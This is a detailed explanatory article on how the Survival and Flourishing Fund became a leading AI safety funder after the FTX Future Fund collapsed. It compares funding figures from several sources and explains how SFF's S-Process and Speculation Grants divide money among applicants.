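# How the Survival and Flourishing Fund became a leading AI safety funder after FTX

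## The funders of AI safety before and after FTX collapsed

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, especially future systems much more capable than people, and to make sure AI benefits humanity. AI companies fund some of this work. Independent research groups, training programmes and policy institutes mostly have nothing to sell, so they depend on donations for salaries, computing power and office space. A handful of donors supply much of that money.

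The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of the main channels for AI safety funding, has organised grant recommendations for donors since 2019. Its principal donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. McAleese, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated 2025), ranks SFF second among funders of AI safety, behind Open Philanthropy. Another large fund, the FTX Future Fund, operated for nine months in 2022. It was financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended when the exchange failed. FTX's collapse may not explain SFF's rise, since SFF was already three years old by then and AI safety had received only a modest share of the Future Fund's money.

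### The funders that outlasted FTX

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. By McAleese's count, it had given about $336 million to AI safety by the end of 2024, roughly 12% of all its donations. Its median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but a few very large grants raised the average to $1.67 million. The largest grants can now be much bigger than that. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety research group, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Staff investigate and recommend grants, but Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decisions through Good Ventures, their own philanthropy. When Good Ventures later decided to stop funding a handful of smaller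 causes, Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise".

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes smaller grants, with a median of $100,000 and an average of $274,000 in AI safety. It calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and arranges their evaluation, and donors then decide where to give. The evaluators are independent and change regularly. A procedure called the S-Process turns their judgments and the donor's into grant amounts. Tallinn, whose wealth McAleese puts at about $900 million, has been the main source of money throughout, although SFF lists Moskovitz as a second source for many grants in 2026.

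The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) works on a smaller scale. Its median AI safety grant is $25,000, which suits individuals who want to change career or do a few months of independent research. A small group of fund managers chooses the grants. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, the managers voted independently on that spring's grants and then reached a consensus through discussion, which produced 21 grants worth $875,150. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) report lists another 13, worth $415,697, most of them with an explanation by the manager who most favored the grant. The LTFF also depends on the larger funders. About 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, according to McAleese, and SFF has given to it as well, so trouble at either can affect people who never applied to them.

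### How SFF began

Before SFF existed, much of Tallinn's giving to organisations went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers working on threats to humanity's survival. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had co-founded BERI and was central to these grants. In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand the work over to "one or more other teams and/or processes", which it did not name. The notice, reposted on an online forum (Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*), put Critch in charge of the hand-off and said he would probably go on advising Tallinn.

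That successor, SFF, started with a grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had itself received the money from Tallinn, and held its first round in the last quarter of 2019. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists two donors, Tallinn and SFF itself. The six evaluators included Critch and Oliver Habryka, who had also published the LTFF's explanations for its grants that spring. The 29 grants ranged from $10,000 to $160,000 and totaled $2.01 million, with $1.09 million from Tallinn and $920,000 from SFF. Since SFF's share also came originally from Tallinn, he was in effect the only donor.

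The round was not mainly for AI safety. The largest recipient, with $300,000 from the two donors together, was the Longevity Research Institute. Ought, a nonprofit that worked on using AI to support human reasoning, came second with $250,000. The round also funded work on charter cities and environmental law. By 2021, before the Future Fund opened, SFF was distributing just under $10 million in each of two rounds a year, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

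### The Future Fund, February to November 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, said he had gone into finance to give his earnings away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. His fortune was once estimated at more than $22 billion. When the FTX Future Fund launched in late February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh made major contributions. The team had four members, with Nick Beckstead as chief executive. AI was one of the fund's many interests, which also included pandemics, institutions, economic growth and effective altruism itself.

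With four people, the fund could not easily look into hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of grants, so it started a regranting programme. It gave outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they thought promising. The programme began with 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by early April. The fund's staff checked each regrantor's recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how well, and it set aside more than $100 million for the trial.

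The fund also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and accepted 4% of them. Other grants the staff found themselves. In June the FTX Future Fund (2022) published its first accounts of all this, which showed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| Route | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
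| Open call | 69 | $26–27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | about $4M |
| All routes | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

The staff-led AI figures come from subtracting the other two routes from the total, so the $4 million is approximate. AI received more grants than any other area but only 15% of the money, less than biosecurity ($30 million) or effective altruism ($34 million). Regrantors chose most of the AI grants. One of these, $5 million to Ought for a research assistant called Elicit, probably accounts for nearly half of the regranted AI money. Many of the others were small, such as $37,500 for one person's research or a few thousand dollars to support a student over the summer.

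The whole fund was split in the same way. Forty-one grants of $500,000 or more totalled $109 million, while 119 grants of less than $50,000 totalled about $2 million. In dollar terms, the later collapse therefore mostly affected a few dozen organisations, but many of the grantees it affected were individuals.

The fund was pleased with regranting. It thought it would not otherwise have heard of most of the grants, and estimated that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor. But more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any grants. The fund described its results on new projects and new people as promising but too early to judge, and it never got the chance to assess them later.

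McAleese gives two figures for the fund's AI safety grants, covering different periods. The fund granted about $20 million from February to June, which matches its own accounts. McAleese also estimates from the fund's grants database that the total was about $32 million by the start of August. McAleese left out later grants because payments made in the three months before the bankruptcy could be demanded back. McAleese warns that even the $32 million may be too high, since the fund may never have paid some of the grants in its database.

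The same doubt applies to totals for the whole fund. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short item on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, treated the $160 million as the staff's commitments alone and added more than $50 million from regrantors. The June accounts fit either reading. Both totals are of money promised, not necessarily paid. Kahn lists a pledge of $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, but its founder, Max Roser, said that the trustees had turned the offer down after their own checks and that no money ever arrived.

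In the second week of November, FTX could no longer pay back its customers. The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November (Fortune, 2022). In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded them. They thought it likely that the fund would fail to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. On 14 November, Kahn wrote that the status of every grant was still unclear. Grantees who had already received money soon faced the question of whether they would have to return it.

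In a comment under the letter, a member of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, explained why Lightcone had taken FTX money despite doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty. Part of the reason was that a grant from FTX left Open Philanthropy and the other funders with more to spend elsewhere. After FTX collapsed, the projects it had funded applied to the remaining funders, which left those funders with less for other projects.

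### Open Philanthropy's response

Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but it expected many more funding requests after the collapse. Within days, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky said that the increased competition for its money meant it would have to raise its "bar", the standard a grant must meet, for all its longtermist work. This was work aimed at humanity's long-run future, which for Open Philanthropy covered AI risk, biosecurity and building up the effective altruism community. It paused most new commitments in these areas until it knew how far to raise the bar, but it would honour existing ones and still make some urgent grants. It expected to spend billions of dollars on these causes over the coming decades.

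FTX was only part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. Kahn put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion, though Karnofsky cautioned that public estimates were well below the resources available because they left out money already in foundations. More people had also been doing longtermist work, and Open Philanthropy had been spending more on them.

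Some readers of the announcement doubted that a higher bar was the right response. One commenter urged Open Philanthropy to spend significantly more over the next year or so. Another replied that an FTX grant did not prove a project was worth keeping, and preferred three-month exit grants that would let people move on to something else. A third said the Future Fund had already used considerable judgment in choosing its grants, and suggested asking its former team which ones they believed in most.

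Open Philanthropy then invited applications from people working in its longtermist areas whose funding the collapse had disrupted, including Future Fund grantees who had never received some or all of their money and those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. They had to meet the same standard as other applicants, with some allowance for the value of stability, and Open Philanthropy warned that a "sizeable fraction" might not meet it.

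The pause lasted until about the end of December. On 30 January 2023, Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how Open Philanthropy had set its new bar for longtermist grants. Staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, by asking which of two grants they would choose if they could make only one. They split some large grants into slices, because the first million dollars may do more good than the second. Then they sorted the list into tiers and considered how much it would cost to fund everything down to a given tier.

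To decide what it could afford, Open Philanthropy asked how much annual spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5% a year, spending about 8% of the starting capital annually exhausts it in roughly 20 years, and spending about 5.5% does so in 50. Open Philanthropy chose a cut-off that left some room for growth. It would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and admitted that choosing the cut-off involved a lot of intuition.

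Under the new standard, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months, by value, would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky's best single guess was that 55% would have passed. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, still expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. But a group that it had supported comfortably in 2021 could no longer count on its support in 2023. The percentages don't show how many AI safety groups were in that position, because they also cover biosecurity and community building. Karnofsky also didn't separate the effect of FTX's collapse from that of the fall in Meta's shares or the growth in applicants, so a group that lost its grant that year might well have lost it even if FTX had survived.

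## How much SFF gave, by its own records and by outside estimates

SFF's grants more than doubled in 2023, the first full year after the Future Fund closed. But they had already more than tripled in 2021, before the Future Fund existed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a total for every round, along with the estimate it gave beforehand. Added up by year, in millions of dollars, these come to:

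| Year | Total | Advance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | 1–2 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 3.3–4.5 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 17–22 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 13–18 |
| 2023 | 42.3 (32.7 without Lightspeed Grants) | 19–31 |
| 2024 | 24.0 | 6–19 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 10–20 |

SFF tends to give more than it expects to. Its total exceeded the top of its expected range in 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025, by almost 75% in 2025.

The totals cover every cause that SFF supports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the Charter Cities Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters alongside dozens of AI groups. The 2024 figure includes the $19.86 million round in that announcement and a $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are safeguards built into AI chips.

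Since 2024 SFF has also had an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without inviting applications. The round totals in the table leave out these grants and most of what Tallinn gives outside SFF. But they include money that SFF has promised and may never pay. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), $9.7 million of the 2025 total was Matching Pledges, which pay out only as the recipient raises money from other donors. Without them the total would be $25.2 million, close to the 2024 total.

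Each of the two rounds in 2023 came to about $21 million, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) attributed only $9.16 million of the second to the S-Process. Another $9.62 million came from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme run by Lightcone Infrastructure with Tallinn as its main donor. Tallinn asked SFF to include it in the announcement. The remaining $2.5 million came from early grants that turned out larger than the process later recommended, including $1 million that Tallinn gave on his own to a research group at MIT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, supplied about $1.5 million of the second round's money.

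Lightspeed had planned to give away $5 million. About 600 applicants asked it for a total of roughly $150 million. It settled its grants before SFF did so that SFF could avoid giving too much to anyone who had applied to both. Many of its grants were small and supported one person's work, such as $2,200 for a podcast on AI risk or $10,600 to help someone learn alignment research. SFF doesn't recommend grants to individuals unless a charity agrees to receive the money for them.

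For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million, its highest advance estimate so far. That included $6–12 million for three new rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Climate and animal projects did not need a connection to AI, so the other $14–28 million is a better guide to what AI safety groups might receive. SFF planned to announce the main results in September 2026 and those of the new rounds by the end of November. The $20–40 million is a forecast, not the total of the 2026 grants SFF already lists.

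### Tallinn's pledge

In 2020, well before FTX failed, Tallinn published *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. He promised that each year from 2020 to 2024 he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Because the pledge used the lowest price, only a lasting rise in ether could increase the commitment. In 2022 the lowest price was $993.64, which committed him to giving at least $19.9 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he gave $23 million.

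He measured his giving in "endpoint grants", meaning money that reaches the organisation doing the work and not an intermediary that passes it on. His results for the five years, in millions of dollars, compare with SFF's rounds as follows:

| Year | Commitment | Tallinn's endpoint grants | SFF rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 14.4 | 22 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 19.9 | 23 | 18.1 |
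| 2023 | 23.8 | 44 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 42.0 | 51 | 24.0 |

The figure for Tallinn's 2020 commitment is approximate because *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* reports only that he exceeded it by about a factor of two. Over the five years, he gave about $144 million, compared with a commitment of about $102 million.

The last two columns measure slightly different things, because SFF's rounds have had other donors and some recommended grants never go ahead, but their totals stayed close until 2023. In 2024 SFF's rounds shrank by $18 million, while Tallinn's giving grew by $7 million to $51 million (Tallinn, 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). More than half of his giving that year must therefore have gone through other channels.

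### McAleese's estimates

For *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese added up grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and several other funds. McAleese counted only work on risks from advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's survival, and excluded work on AI's effects on jobs, privacy, fairness or disinformation.

To avoid double counting, McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's donations to the LTFF from its total. The overview does not describe a similar correction for SFF's donations to the LTFF. SFF and Lightspeed together recommended about $762,000 for the LTFF in the second half of 2023, which is too little to change the ranking.

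Grants that run for several years cause a bigger distortion, because McAleese counts the whole sum in the year of the award. Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, was meant to last five years, but McAleese counts all of it in 2021. One large award can therefore make a funder's giving appear to rise sharply and then fall.

The main count leaves out smaller funders, academic grants, most individual donors and the AI companies' own spending. McAleese separately estimated that four companies spent about $32 million a year (range $19–54 million), by multiplying the size of their safety teams by about twice a typical salary. That is slightly more than SFF gave to AI safety in 2023, so SFF's second-place ranking applies only among grantmakers.

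McAleese's figures for the three main grantmakers in 2023 and 2024 are below. The shares are of the three together.

| Funder | 2023 | Share | 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46M | 57% | $63.6M | 79% |
| SFF | $30M | 37% | $13.2M | 16% |
| LTFF | $4.3M | 5% | $4M | 5% |
| Total | $80.3M | | $80.8M | |

The total hardly changed, but SFF's share fell by more than half, mostly because of what McAleese counted. The $13.2 million is the AI safety part of SFF's main 2024 round, and excludes the hardware round, which was also about AI, and everything Tallinn gave outside SFF.

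Tallinn did not say how much of his $51 million went to AI safety, but SFF's grants give two possible proportions. On McAleese's figures, AI safety received 66% of the main 2024 round. The forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* arrived at 86% for the following year, by checking the websites of all 89 organisations that SFF recommended and assigning each to one or two causes. If Tallinn divided the rest of his money in the same way, the 2024 shares would be:

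| What counts | Amount | Tallinn's or SFF's share | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF's main round | $13.2M | 16% | 79% |
| Main and hardware rounds | $17.3M | 20% | 75% |
| All Tallinn's grants, 66% to AI | $34M | 33% | 63% |
| All Tallinn's grants, 86% to AI | $44M | 39% | 57% |

The same calculation for 2023 gives Tallinn about 38%, so his share may not have fallen. The assumption is weak, though, because grants he made outside SFF could have had a quite different mix of causes.

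Open Philanthropy's figures are probably too low, because it adds many grants to its public database months after making them. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) compiled grants across effective altruism. A reader noted that the database might be missing up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, and Jacco added a second analysis with higher figures. McAleese counted the 2024 grants in January 2025, so that count would have had the same problem. If half of the 2024 spending was also missing, Open Philanthropy's true figure would be about $127 million, and Tallinn's share would be at most a quarter.

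### Counts from 2026

By 2026 SFF was no longer second. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated guide from the crowdfunding platform Manifund, gives these estimates for 2025:

| Funder | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M |
| SFF | $35M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and much of its $60 million is their money. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds work on animal welfare. The bulletin is meant to count only AI safety funding, but its figure for SFF matches the whole 2025 round. AI grants made up 86% of that round, or about $30 million, which is level with Macroscopic's figure. The bulletin's 2026 forecast for SFF was $30 million, the midpoint of SFF's own range. The forecast was far higher for Coefficient Giving, and also higher for Longview ($350 million), the OpenAI Foundation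 ($250 million) and Macroscopic ($100 million). That would put SFF fifth, even though its own giving would not have fallen much.

These figures aren't directly comparable with McAleese's series. Part of the increase from $63.6 million to $400 million in a year comes from a wider definition. Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI ($324.3 million in 2025) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million), some of which may not be for AI work. But some of the growth is real. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, which is more than its public database shows for the whole AI fund.

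Manifund has also built a much larger database, Trace, which covers more than 700 funders and $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003. McAleese counted only about $400 million from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF combined. Much of the gap must come from grants made since 2024 and from funders McAleese left out. Some entries in Trace are guesses. *Announcing Trace* explains that automated programs gather most of the data and that users can correct it.

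### What explains the rise in 2023

SFF was probably already the second-largest fund for AI safety in 2021. McAleese put its AI grants since 2019 at $53 million, of which $30 million came in 2023. That leaves at most $23 million for 2019 to 2022, or about half of what SFF distributed in those years. If the same share applied in 2021, SFF would have given nearly $10 million to AI safety that year, about as much as the LTFF had spent on it in its whole history. A few individual donors gave more than SFF in 2021, including an anonymous cryptocurrency holder who gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but they did not run grant programmes.

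The Future Fund overtook SFF in 2022. Even by the lower estimate, it had promised $20 million to AI safety by June, which was more in four months than SFF gave to all causes in a year. SFF returned to second place when FTX failed, and would have done so even if its own giving had not increased.

That explains the ranking but not the extra money. SFF's total rose by about $24 million in 2023, and Tallinn's pledge can explain only a little of that. His minimum commitment rose by $3.9 million that year, while his actual giving rose by $21 million, to $44 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*. The pledge could explain much more of the earlier rise. Between 2020 and 2021, the commitment grew by about $12 million and his giving by about $18 million, so a higher ether price could account for two-thirds of the increase that first made SFF a large fund.

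The timing in 2023 does fit FTX's exit. SFF gave out $21 million in the first round of the year, twice as much as in the previous round and twice its estimate. FTX's former grantees were looking for other donors at the time, and Lightspeed's many small grants to individuals resembled those of the Future Fund's regrantors. SFF and the Future Fund also funded some of the same recipients. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, received $250,000 from the Future Fund for a survey in 2022 and $341,000 from SFF's second round in 2023. This doesn't prove that one grant replaced the other, and SFF had exceeded its estimates before FTX failed.

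Growing interest in AI fits the timing equally well, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. It also fits where the money went. If AI safety received about half of SFF's grants in 2022, its funding rose from roughly $9 million that year to $30 million the next, which accounts for nearly all of SFF's growth. The Future Fund had spent more on biosecurity and on effective altruism than on AI, so a donor trying to replace it in every area would have spread the new money more widely. But Tallinn could have chosen to fill only the gap in AI.

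Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, Jacco found more money going to AI than over the previous five years or so, and about the same amount to other long-term risks. Tallinn's short reports for 2022 and 2023 don't mention FTX, though they give no reasons for the amounts at all. Tallinn told a reader of the 2023 report that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race". Demand for SFF's money also kept growing long after FTX's former grantees had found other funding or closed. In 2025 Tallinn described SFF's funds as "getting ridiculously contested".

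The records don't show how much of the $24 million to attribute to each cause, because both could have contributed to the same grant. An AI safety group might have lost its FTX money in November 2022, and by the spring it was also working on a subject that donors considered much more urgent. The effect of FTX's collapse on SFF's ranking is clearer. The Future Fund promised about $32 million to AI safety in roughly half a year, more than SFF gave in all of 2023. If FTX had survived and kept up that pace, SFF would have ranked third even in its best year.

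## How SFF's method divides the money

In a round of SFF's S-Process, six to twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, judge how much good each applicant would do with funding. Tallinn, the Funder, judges the Recommenders and decides how much of his money each of them should direct, rather than picking grants one by one. The "S" stands for "simulation", because software shows where the money would go before he commits any of it.

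### Applications and Speculation Grants

An applicant fills in one long form, which also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant. About 40 people, called Speculators, can approve these early grants, in principle within a week, while the full round takes months. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the round. Recommenders can let in an applicant without one, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

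The early grant is an advance on the later one. If the round's recommendation is larger than the Speculator's early grant, SFF pays the difference. Otherwise SFF pays nothing more, and the applicant keeps the early grant. In 2025 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $235,000 early, and the round's recommendation was only $85,000, so under the rule the institute keeps the $235,000 and receives nothing more.

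According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), a Speculator typically has $400,000 to give, and the combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. After each round, SFF refills the budgets according to how highly the Recommenders valued the grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 gives away $50,000. The Recommenders judge this to be as valuable as $33,000 would be if every dollar were as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has set aside enough to refill budgets at three times that value, so the Speculator receives $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. Speculators can still back projects that the Recommenders are likely to dislike, but they will have less to give next time.

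### The simulation

Each Recommender draws curves, called marginal utility functions, showing how much good the next dollar to each applicant would do. The Recommenders then discuss their assessments and revise their curves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has been a Recommender in four rounds. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), he described three or four three-hour meetings, with reading and calls to applicants in between.

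The Funder draws the same kind of curve for each Recommender. The software then hands out the money in slices of $1,000. Each slice goes to the Recommender the Funder values most at that point, and then to the applicant that Recommender values most. The software updates all the values after each slice. Money from any Recommender lowers the value of an applicant's next dollar, so two Recommenders who like the same group do not both fund it in full.

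Suppose the Funder has a budget of 200, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The Funder values Recommender A at 10 − x/20 and Recommender B at 8 − y/20, where x and y are the amounts they have directed so far. The first 40 goes to A, which lowers A's value from 10 to 8, the same as B's. A and B then split the remaining 160 equally, so A directs 120 in total and B directs 80.

A values applicant P at 10 − p/10 and applicant Q at 6 − q/10. P gets A's first 40, which brings its value down to Q's starting value of 6. P and Q then split the other 80 equally, so P ends with 80 and Q with 40. B values only applicant R, at 8 − r/20, so R gets all of B's 80. R receives as much as P, although A would have given it nothing.

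The software never compares A's numbers with B's. If A multiplied every value by ten, the grants would stay the same, because only the order in which A funds applicants matters. Recommenders can direct more money only by persuading the Funder.

A simple average of the Recommenders' curves would divide the 200 differently:

| Method | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Process | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Average of A and B | 70 | 30 | 100 |
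| Average of eleven Recommenders like A and one like B | 95 | 55 | 50 |

With only two Recommenders, R does better under the average, which gives A and B equal weight and ignores the Funder's preference for A. But if eleven Recommenders agreed with A, R would get only 50, and only after P and Q had received about 145 between them. In the S-Process, R would still get 80 as long as the Funder trusted B with that much.

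SFF says its process intentionally favors grants that at least one Recommender is excited about over grants that everyone likes. Other Recommenders can publicly disown a recommendation, but that does not cancel it. In 2025, at least two disowned the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, but the company was still due to receive $667,000.

Since 2024, SFF has supplemented its human Recommenders with the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant that averages their curves with equal weight. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. The human Recommenders directed only the other $243,000, so many of them probably valued FAR AI without putting it near the top of their lists.

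Because the curves extend beyond the money available, SFF can also simulate a larger budget. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates adding $5 million and then $15 million to that year's budget, to show other donors where their money might go. METR, a group that tests what advanced AI models can do, would have received $220,000 of the first sum and $1.21 million of the second, the largest increase of any applicant. A year earlier, Mowshowitz had said he ranked METR's larger needs low because he expected others to fund its work, which he thought was excellent, and wanted to save money for groups that would struggle to find another donor.

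### The 2025 results by track

Since 2024 the Recommenders have worked in three tracks. Six are in the Main Track, three in the Fairness Track and three in the Freedom Track. The Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to help people with little power. For the Freedom Track, the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists aims such as protecting free speech, privacy, private property and self-governing territories. The amounts that each track directed, in millions of dollars, differed widely from SFF's estimates:

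| Recommenders | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Fairness Track | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Freedom Track | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Synthetic Mean | none | 1.69 | none | 3.58 |

In 2025 the three Freedom Track Recommenders directed 41% of the money, nearly as much as the six in the Main Track. Much of the Freedom Track's money went to general AI safety work. Applicants could flag their projects for the Freedom Track, the Fairness Track or both. Projects flagged for freedom, including those flagged for both, received $11.82 million from all Recommenders combined, so at least $2.2 million of the Freedom Track's money must have gone to projects not flagged for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that Recommenders had "crossed track boundaries substantially", which made the totals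 by track less meaningful.

One group of Recommenders can account for most of an organisation's recommended funding, as happened with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Its recommended total in the round was $1.607 million, about thirty times as much as in 2024. Of this, $1.561 million came from Freedom Track Recommenders, $46,000 from the Main Track, and nothing from the Fairness Track or the average. The Main Track's figure may be low partly because Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was one of the track's six Recommenders and presumably could not fund his own organisation.

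MIRI could not count on most of this money either, because $1.392 million of it was a Matching Pledge, which depended on other donors. MIRI had already received the other $215,000 as a Speculation Grant. The algorithm favors applicants who accept Matching Pledges, so the large total reflects the type of grant as well as the Recommenders' enthusiasm.

The tracks brought in people with different priorities but did not reserve a fixed sum for each priority. The Fairness Track fell short of its estimate, while the Freedom Track exceeded the top of its range by $10 million. The amount a Recommender directs depends on the Funder, so the difference mainly reflects how Tallinn valued the Recommenders and what they wanted to fund.

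### What Recommenders and applicants reported

SFF tells Recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. A Recommender who spent all 30 hours reading would have had 15 minutes for each of the roughly 120 applications in 2025, and nine minutes for each of the roughly 200 in 2026. In 2024, when there were well over 100 applications, Mowshowitz read most of them once and looked further only if something stood out. He usually spent no more than an hour on the phone with even the applicants he investigated most closely. He estimated that his decisions alone affected about $1 million.

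Mowshowitz wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he now sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours and still felt short of time. He thought the process was "under a lot of strain" but still viewed it positively overall. A Main Track Recommender from the same round was more critical in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF had asked for an initial score on every application within one hour, or about 20 seconds each. This Recommender probably read no application in full and said that others often relied on AI summaries.

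The head of SFC, the company that runs SFF, replied that Recommenders had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50, and could split the closer investigations among themselves. That makes the task more manageable, but three-quarters of the applicants might get only a skim from any given Recommender. Mowshowitz thought the repeated skimming used up much of the time. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, would let Recommenders specialise and skip subjects they know little about. He has a stake in the argument because he has since launched a rival platform, Lightcone Commons, that works this way.

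The shortage of time also favors applicants with connections. Mowshowitz was most confident when someone he trusted was running a project or vouching for it, or when he could check an impressive achievement himself. He tried to correct for this but doubted he had done enough. He thought some strong projects from outsiders lost out because he had no time to investigate them.

SFF changes some of its Recommenders each round, which gives rejected applicants a partly new audience. An SFF representative, replying to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), said that three to six of the six to twelve Recommenders usually return. Their return preserves some knowledge of past applicants, but also some of the same connections. Five of the nine people SFF named as Recommenders in 2025 were also on its public list of Speculators, so an outsider may need to convince members of the same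 circle twice.

Separate tracks bring in more people but can make it harder to share the work. In 2024, Mowshowitz could discuss applications with only the two other members of the Freedom Track.

The shape of the curves has also affected how much applicants ask for. Before 2024, a Recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent between them. If the curve is a straight line starting at 10 and a group can use $100,000, the value reaches zero at that amount. If the group claims to need $500,000, its hundred-thousandth dollar is still worth 8. Asking for more therefore made it easier to get even the first $100,000. Mowshowitz pointed this out after his first round, in 2021, and in 2024 he found many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent.

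SFF has since let Recommenders build curves from several straight pieces, so they can value the first $100,000 highly and the rest at little or nothing. Mowshowitz thought applicants probably still benefited from asking for somewhat more, but much less than before, and at least one Recommender held inflated requests against applicants. Recommenders can also set the new curves badly. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, one experienced Recommender in 2026 initially gave no value to any funding beyond $1.7 million per applicant, then changed some of the curves after an objection.

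Applicants complained mainly about the form. Austin Chen, who applied in 2026 on behalf of Manifund, told Habryka it was the most complicated application process he had seen. Habryka said applicants had to enter answers in several places and explain why they needed money quickly, even if they did not. SFC's head replied that the question about urgency was optional, and that a shorter form would attract more careless applications and take attention away from serious ones. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's much easier.

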